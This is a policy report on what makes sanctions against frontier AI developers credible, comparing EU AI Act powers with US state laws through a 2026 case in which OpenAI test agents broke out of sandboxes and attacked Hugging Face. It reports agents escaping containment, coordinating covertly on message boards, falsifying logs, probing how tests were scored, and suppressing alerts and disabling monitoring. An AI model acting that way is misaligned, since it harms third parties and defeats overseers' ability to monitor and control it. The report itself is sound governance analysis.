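# Credible sanctions for breaking AI development rules: penalties, enforcement bodies and what they depend on

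## What makes a sanction for breaking AI development rules credible?

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable current AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A sanction is a punishment or restriction that an authority imposes on such a company for breaking a rule. Sanctions include fines, orders to halt a project, the loss of a licence and penalties on managers. Governments have begun to write binding rules for these companies. The effect of those rules depends on whether a developer that stands to gain from breaking them expects to suffer for it.

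AI development rules are legal duties that govern how a company trains, tests, secures and internally uses a model. Training a frontier model means using software to adjust its internal numbers, which can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then tests the model and often uses it internally before any customer sees it. Rules on use cover what customers do later, such as whether a bank may let a model reject loan applicants. Breaking a rule on use usually leaves a victim who can complain, but the evidence that a developer broke a development rule may exist only on its own computers.

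Lawmakers often use a compute threshold to decide which companies a development rule covers. A duty or ban applies if training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. The threshold is convenient in law because a developer can work out its own figure before training starts, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Violations of development rules come in four kinds. A developer can fail to report an incident, such as its software breaking into someone else's servers, to the authority within the few days the law allows. It can break its own published safety framework, which commits it to certain tests and precautions, for instance by running a powerful model without the monitoring it promised. It can ignore a safeguard required by law, such as a duty to cut test machines off from the internet. Or it can carry out a prohibited training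 run, one that exceeds a compute limit set by statute or treaty. A rule that holds companies to their own frameworks does little to constrain a company that promised little. Timing is the difficulty with prohibited runs, because a fine imposed after the run has finished leaves the developer with the model.

### Five conditions

A credible sanction is one that a developer expects to suffer if it breaks the rule, soon enough and heavily enough to change its decision. That expectation is reasonable only if five things hold together:

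1. Somebody who can alert the authority detects the violation.
2. The authority can prove it to the standard a court requires.
3. The authority has the legal power to sanction this company for this act.
4. The authority is willing to use that power.
5. The sanction arrives before the developer has secured the gain or done the harm.

If each of the five conditions has a 0.8 probability of holding, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A developer that broke the rules would therefore escape the sanction about two times in three.

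The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the probability that an authority imposes it. If enforcement takes five steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success, that probability is about 0.33. Tripling the fine triples the expected penalty without changing the probability, which may be enough when every step is at least moderately likely to succeed. But if the chance of detection is only 0.05 and the other four steps stay at 0.8, the probability drops to about 0.02, and the fine would have to be sixteen times as large to keep the expected penalty the same. If violations are never detected, the expected penalty is zero regardless of the fine.

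This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. A government reluctant to punish a company probably also pays for few inspectors, so failures would tend to coincide. The probability would be 0.8 if they coincided perfectly and zero if no two ever coincided. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and a real authority would need a separate figure for each kind of violation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

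These conditions can be applied to a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) to retrieve a secret string from a vulnerable program. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They also ran without some of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to see the models' full ability. The sandboxes shared one outside connection, to an internal service named Artifactory from which agents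 could install software packages.

The trouble began during training, two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw the agents' message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

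A second warning came on 27 June, according to the technical report OpenAI published alongside this account. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. The next day security staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked credentials and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew of, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled this response did not know of the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

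Within a day of the restart, the agents had a new message board, this time written in folder names, and a new route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, not yet knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI did not begin the investigation that connected the two events until 19 July, when an alert revealed agents inside its research systems. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July, went public on 21 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

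A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident in September. According to the summary in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. For July, OpenAI's own chronology lists the alerts on the 5th and 19th and the investigations that followed. In both accounts, people inside the company had the decisive facts about six weeks before the break-in, but those facts did not reach anyone who used them to stop the tests.

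In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It attributed the agents' conduct to cheating that training had rewarded, persistence on tasks that may have had no solution, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the secret strings, but wrongly believed that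 the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

METR found that agents had falsified some logged commands, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an authority could not fully rely on such logs as proof. METR also investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded May, and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope, and METR did not check the company's report. METR said that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected judgement calls in the drafting. The published record of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

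Other developers then looked at their own tests. Anthropic began a search on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the machines online. One model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while a third stopped once it recognised this. A later, much larger search brought the total to four cases, all in the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta also disclosed hacks of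 real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The most important detail for enforcement in Anthropic's account is that neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. If the company had not searched, or had kept quiet about what it found, the first of the five conditions would probably not have been met.

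### Which rule did OpenAI break?

OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion a day after linking it to its agents. An authority would therefore have had nothing to punish under a rule that counts the reporting deadline from when the company understands an incident. If the rule instead required a report within a few days of any employee first seeing forbidden internet access, the deadline would have passed around the beginning of June.

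Whether OpenAI broke its own commitments depends on whether those commitments covered internal tests that deliberately ran with reduced safeguards. California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive and that it created a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The European Commission is looking into the incident under EU law.

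A mandated safeguard would fit the facts best. If a law had required developers to isolate hacking tests effectively, OpenAI's decision to resume two days after it discovered an administrator-level compromise would have been an obvious target for sanctions. Without such a law, the plaintiffs in a private class action rely on a more general California computer-fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Neither American nor EU law banned training such a model.

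So the most important decision, the restart on 7 July, may not have broken any rule written for AI development. A strict isolation rule would have covered it, but Anthropic would have broken that rule too, even though its staff did not know that the test machines were online. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a company that overlooked its own warnings deserves the same penalty as one that did not know its set-up was faulty.

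### The case for relying on voluntary commitments

The American federal government instead expects developers to police themselves and existing law to deal with whatever goes wrong. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government early access to their models. The review is voluntary, and the final order cut it from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). On 29 September the White House reached an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories promised internal controls over their models' capabilities and behaviour, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White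 House announced no enforcement mechanism.

Trump argues that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A statute could become outdated just as fast. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions of governance remain open. Existing law already exposes developers to some legal risk. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

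Heavy penalties could make the next company search less and disclose less, a worry METR raised about its own report. The best evidence for this concern comes from the summer's incidents. Anthropic started its search on its own initiative two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts. The public knows much of what it does about these incidents because companies volunteered the information.

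But voluntary action came late, producing thorough reports in August after failing to stop a test in June. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in a further pledge, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the pledge lacked effective enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

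The September accord has since become more specific. In early December the six companies agreed to form a model-safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to hold a first compliance meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, which refers to xAI as SpaceX). Dates make a broken promise easy to detect and prove, but they do not meet the third condition, because the accord gives no authority the power to punish a company that misses them. Existing law can supply that power in some cases, but meeting the fifth condition is still difficult. California filed its suit four months after the agents broke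 into Hugging Face.

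## What can the European Union impose on AI developers, and has it?

The AI Act, a European Union law of 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the kind of power that the White House accord left out. The Act treats frontier developers as providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Every such provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for dangers of large-scale harm. These include cyber offence and loss of control over AI, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

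Developers have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, its AI Office held talks with developers about their safety practices. The talks are to continue, and the Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

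### From an information request to a fine

A formal case would normally start with an information request. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider must keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains responsible for answers that its lawyers send. These requests help the Commission gather proof, but the developer decides what to hand over, and the Commission needs another source to notice an omission.

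If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member state representatives. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued in July, allows access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), its source code, the machines that host it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, and in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

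On paper, this power to examine a model is much more than METR had in August, when it worked at OpenAI's invitation and within dates that OpenAI chose. But much of what went wrong in July was due to people, and evaluating a model would not reveal why on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm. To learn that, the Commission would have to rely on information requests, because Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to search a company's offices or question its employees.

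Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but this clause omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can request safety measures only after carrying out an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. A developer can shorten the process by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding in exchange for taking no further action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising remedies, without a finding that it broke the law. If the company later ignores its promises, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

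Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine. These measures apply only to the market, and do not oblige a developer to stop training a model or using it internally.

The July regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds at first examination. The regulation gives a ban on bringing a model to market as an example of such a measure, so other orders are conceivable. A developer might raise the untested objection that the Act itself mentions only requests, and that a procedural regulation cannot create a power to give orders.

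A fine is the last step in enforcement. Article 101 caps it at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, withholding information or giving misleading answers, denying access to a model, or ignoring a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The single ceiling is good design because a lower ceiling for withholding information would give a company with a serious violation a reason to hide it.

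A fine also requires intent or negligence, and the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. These criteria partly distinguish OpenAI, which restarted its tests despite a known compromise, from Anthropic, which could argue that a misunderstanding with a partner was an honest mistake. The Commission would probably reply that checking whether a hacking test has an internet connection is a basic precaution.

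Developers have considerable rights of defence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, and outside lawyers and technical experts can see almost the whole file under a duty of confidentiality. Article 94 adds procedural rights from the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act (Recital 169). It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the risk of an increase gives a company with a weak case some reason not to appeal.

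### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a consistent account in an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, saying that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler reports that they were less simple than the title suggests and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

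Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not get these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

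In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic a separate set of questions about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The questions covered every instance in which a model had escaped containment, whether the escapes had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

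A request for "every instance" lets the Commission, which cannot see inside a company, ask about incidents it does not know of. A developer that leaves one out commits a separate violation, under the same 3% ceiling, and a later leak or whistleblower could expose both the incident and the omission. This makes detection somewhat less of a burden, but only if developers think an omission is likely to come out.

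Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, neither company had faced a penalty or a formal proceeding under the Act over break-ins that had been public since July.

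Opening a proceeding would only start the route to a possible fine, and that route is slow if the Commission's record with online platforms is a guide. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how platforms manage content and risk, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, and cases against TikTok, Meta and AliExpress followed. Christoph notes that none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but thinks they changed behaviour anyway because platforms saw that the Commission was willing to act. If the AI Office works at a similar pace, a case opened this winter is unlikely to end in a fine before 2028, and by then two developers that release new models several times a year will have moved on to newer ones.

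Staffing will not speed up enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before the powers began. Anthropic's first search of its own tests covered about 3,900 runs for each member of that unit, so to check that many, the Office would have to rely on software or on searches by the companies. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has given the unit outside help from the scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and, in its *Call for participants*, invited experts to advise it on evaluations embedded in the developers.

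### What signing the Code of Practice does

Because it has so few staff, the Office depends on developers complying willingly. Its main instrument for this is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details how a provider can meet its duties under the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. As of May, Meta was the most prominent large developer that had not signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

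Signing mostly changes how the Commission treats a company. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, while other developers can expect more information requests and have to answer in greater detail. Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code of practice, though it doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company that kept its commitments could ask for a lower fine, and the Commission could treat a broken commitment as a reason to raise it.

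Signing the Code does not give a developer immunity. Both companies now facing questions about escaped agents had signed it. The arrangement makes sense for an office of this size, which can then concentrate on developers it knows less about. Its weakness is that this summer the Office would have been concentrating on developers outside the Code rather than on these two companies.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

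The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail before anyone examines the facts, because the AI Act exempts research. Euronews, which first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

Article 2 contains two exemptions. Paragraph 6 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which fits a university's experimental model better than one a company intends to sell. Paragraph 8 is the more serious obstacle because it excludes all research, testing and development work on AI systems and models from the Act until they go on the market or into service. Recital 25, part of the explanatory preamble, makes clear that this includes research and testing aimed at a commercial product.

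ExploitGym was a test that agents ran while OpenAI was still training them. The lawyers Constantin describes conclude that if the models had not been released, the Act did not apply to the test, however badly OpenAI isolated it.

People familiar with the Commission's plans reply that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc. On this view, the violation is the company's general handling of risk, and the break-in is evidence of it. Article 55 gives this some support, because it lists a model's development, along with its marketing and use, as a possible source of the systemic risks that a provider must assess. OpenAI also notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported, although a company can do that as a precaution without accepting that the Act applies. On 9 October, Virkkunen called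 the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The problem with the reply is that Article 2 defines the scope of the whole Act, including Article 55. A duty to assess risks from development cannot easily bind a developer during an activity to which the Act "does not apply". One way to reconcile the two articles is to read the duty as starting when a model reaches the market, but covering how the company developed it. Under that reading, the Commission would have a case only about released models, not about a model that never leaves the company.

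The exemption in paragraph 8 ends when a model goes on the market, so much depends on which models were involved. Stan names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two that broke out. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU when it ran the tests, the exemption would not protect its tests of Sol. The same question arises for each of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents.

Two other arguments against the exemption look weaker. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an accident. The second is that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the exemption arguably no longer covers a model that a developer's staff rely on for daily work, even if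 no customer has seen it. That would matter a great deal for frontier developers, but it does not apply to ExploitGym, where the agents were only taking a test.

Timing is another obstacle to a fine. The agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. OpenAI's duties already applied, but it could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before that date. The Commission would be safer fining OpenAI for a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company had still not corrected, or for a misleading answer to the October questions. However, a company could refuse to describe activities that it considers exempt, because Article 91 covers information needed to assess compliance with the Act.

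The literal text favours the developers on unreleased models. The Commission has a better case if the models were already on the market, or if it can show that the same poor risk management also affected released models.

If the exemption holds, the EU has few rules on development itself. A developer could run hacking tests without proper isolation, or train a model of any size, and the Act would not apply until the model went on the market or into service. At release, the Commission could ask how the company had tested the model, and restrict sales if an evaluation raised serious concerns. This would give a developer planning a European launch a commercial reason to test carefully. But the Commission would not have this leverage over a model that the company kept for its own research or sold only outside the EU, and it would come too late to address harm that occurred during a test. Other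 EU law, such as data protection law, would still apply, but it was not written to deal with escaped AI agents.

EU lawmakers could narrow the exemption. Their most recent amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force in July 2026. Under the current text, only the Court of Justice can settle the dispute, and it will probably do so only if a developer challenges a Commission decision. If OpenAI and Anthropic instead offer commitments and the Commission accepts them, both companies may improve their tests, but the next developer still won't know whether the Act covers its tests.

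## What can American authorities impose on AI developers, and have they?

Some American law applies to tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own published safety rules. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in, but he brought both claims under older, more general laws. Members of Congress have proposed heavier sanctions, but Congress has enacted none of them.

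### The state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law written specifically for the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

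The company must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the company must send the same office regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The penalty section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four violations by large developers: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement the Act forbids, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

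New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that does not file its disclosures also owes $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), which comes to $365,000 a year.

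New York's law kept a specialised office, which California lacks. The office is a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services with the authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will fund it through fees and send it their safety reports (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). The original bill gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plans (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The attorney general still brings the lawsuits, so the officials who read the reports will work in a different department from those who can punish a developer.

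| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Main violations | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the company's own framework | Breach of the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, among others |
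| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. It otherwise resembles the two earlier laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

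None of these laws bans a training run or sets a technical standard for isolating a hacking test. The penalties are fixed sums, so they shrink relative to revenue as a company grows. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, whereas the EU's ceiling is 3% of turnover and rises with it. The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, because a developer that broke its framework for two months might have committed one violation or sixty, one for each day.

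### Can California check what developers tell it?

SB 53 does not assign anyone to check routinely whether developers follow their frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents that the companies write themselves, and the Act requires no independent audit. If a company promised to monitor its agents continuously and then switched the monitoring off for a week, the state would probably find out only from an employee, an accident or a journalist. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which is the closest it comes to inspection.

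The public will learn even less. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on employees' disclosures. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so a reader could see that incidents had doubled but not which company was responsible.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), together with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations, argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that outsiders cannot tell whether companies are keeping even their own safety commitments. They said audits must therefore be mandatory and independent, and the government must set the standards. Their complaint was about voluntary disclosure, but much of it also applies to SB 53, which makes disclosure compulsory but does not ensure that anyone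 checks it.

In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote that collective safety would depend both on transparency and on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. They also expected that smaller companies might need additional legislation later.

California had reasonable grounds for starting with published frameworks. Nobody in 2025 knew which precautions would work for the models of 2027, and a technical standard written into statute could have become outdated. A published framework at least gives the state a written promise to enforce and lets outsiders compare companies' precautions. Politics also limited the choice, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. He described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and Illinois has since added the audits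 that California left out.

That case explains the 2025 decision better than it justifies leaving the law unchanged. Publishing a framework on a website does nothing about missed warnings like OpenAI's unless someone checks how the company applies it. Illinois's audit requirement is the most direct remedy so far, but developers will have released several more generations of models before the first audit is due.

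### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents and information, on 30 September. Forty-seven days later, it sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, as Boone reported, but California's case is about how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

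The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue, and describes further attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information. The state still has to prove these allegations.

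The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not provide. In particular, he alleges that it failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

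Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Traditional examples include a polluted river or a blocked road. Bonta's lawyers apply the concept to the internet, arguing that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the lawyers fear agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

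The most striking allegation is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it told Bonta's investigators there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count does not measure severity, so an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that took over a server. But it shows that the summer's voluntary disclosures, though unusually detailed about one incident, were a poor guide to how often such incidents happened.

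Bonta's office says it could not find out more. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the office's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, California had learned how many incidents there were but little about what happened in them, despite its power to demand documents.

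The lawsuit may solve part of this problem. In American civil litigation, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. California's lawyers could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue in June. The European Commission has no power to do this under the AI Act. OpenAI can contest individual demands, and a judge would decide how much to allow.

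Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful and to remove the danger to the public. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

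The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins of their own. But OpenAI's was the largest known attack, and it followed warnings inside the company. Bonta's office had also said that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The lawsuit adds to the worry that penalties discourage disclosure. Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer reading the complaint could conclude that its lawyers should approve every safety report. It could also conclude that disclosing 27 incidents out of more than 80 is worse than disclosing all of them, because the difference is now part of a deception case. Which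 conclusion developers draw will depend largely on whether the court treats candour as a reason for leniency.

### Why Bonta turned to older laws

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and Bonta's allegations seem to match two of the violations it lists, making misleading statements about safety and failing to follow the company's own framework. But the caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and he seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, not the $1 million possible under SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice.

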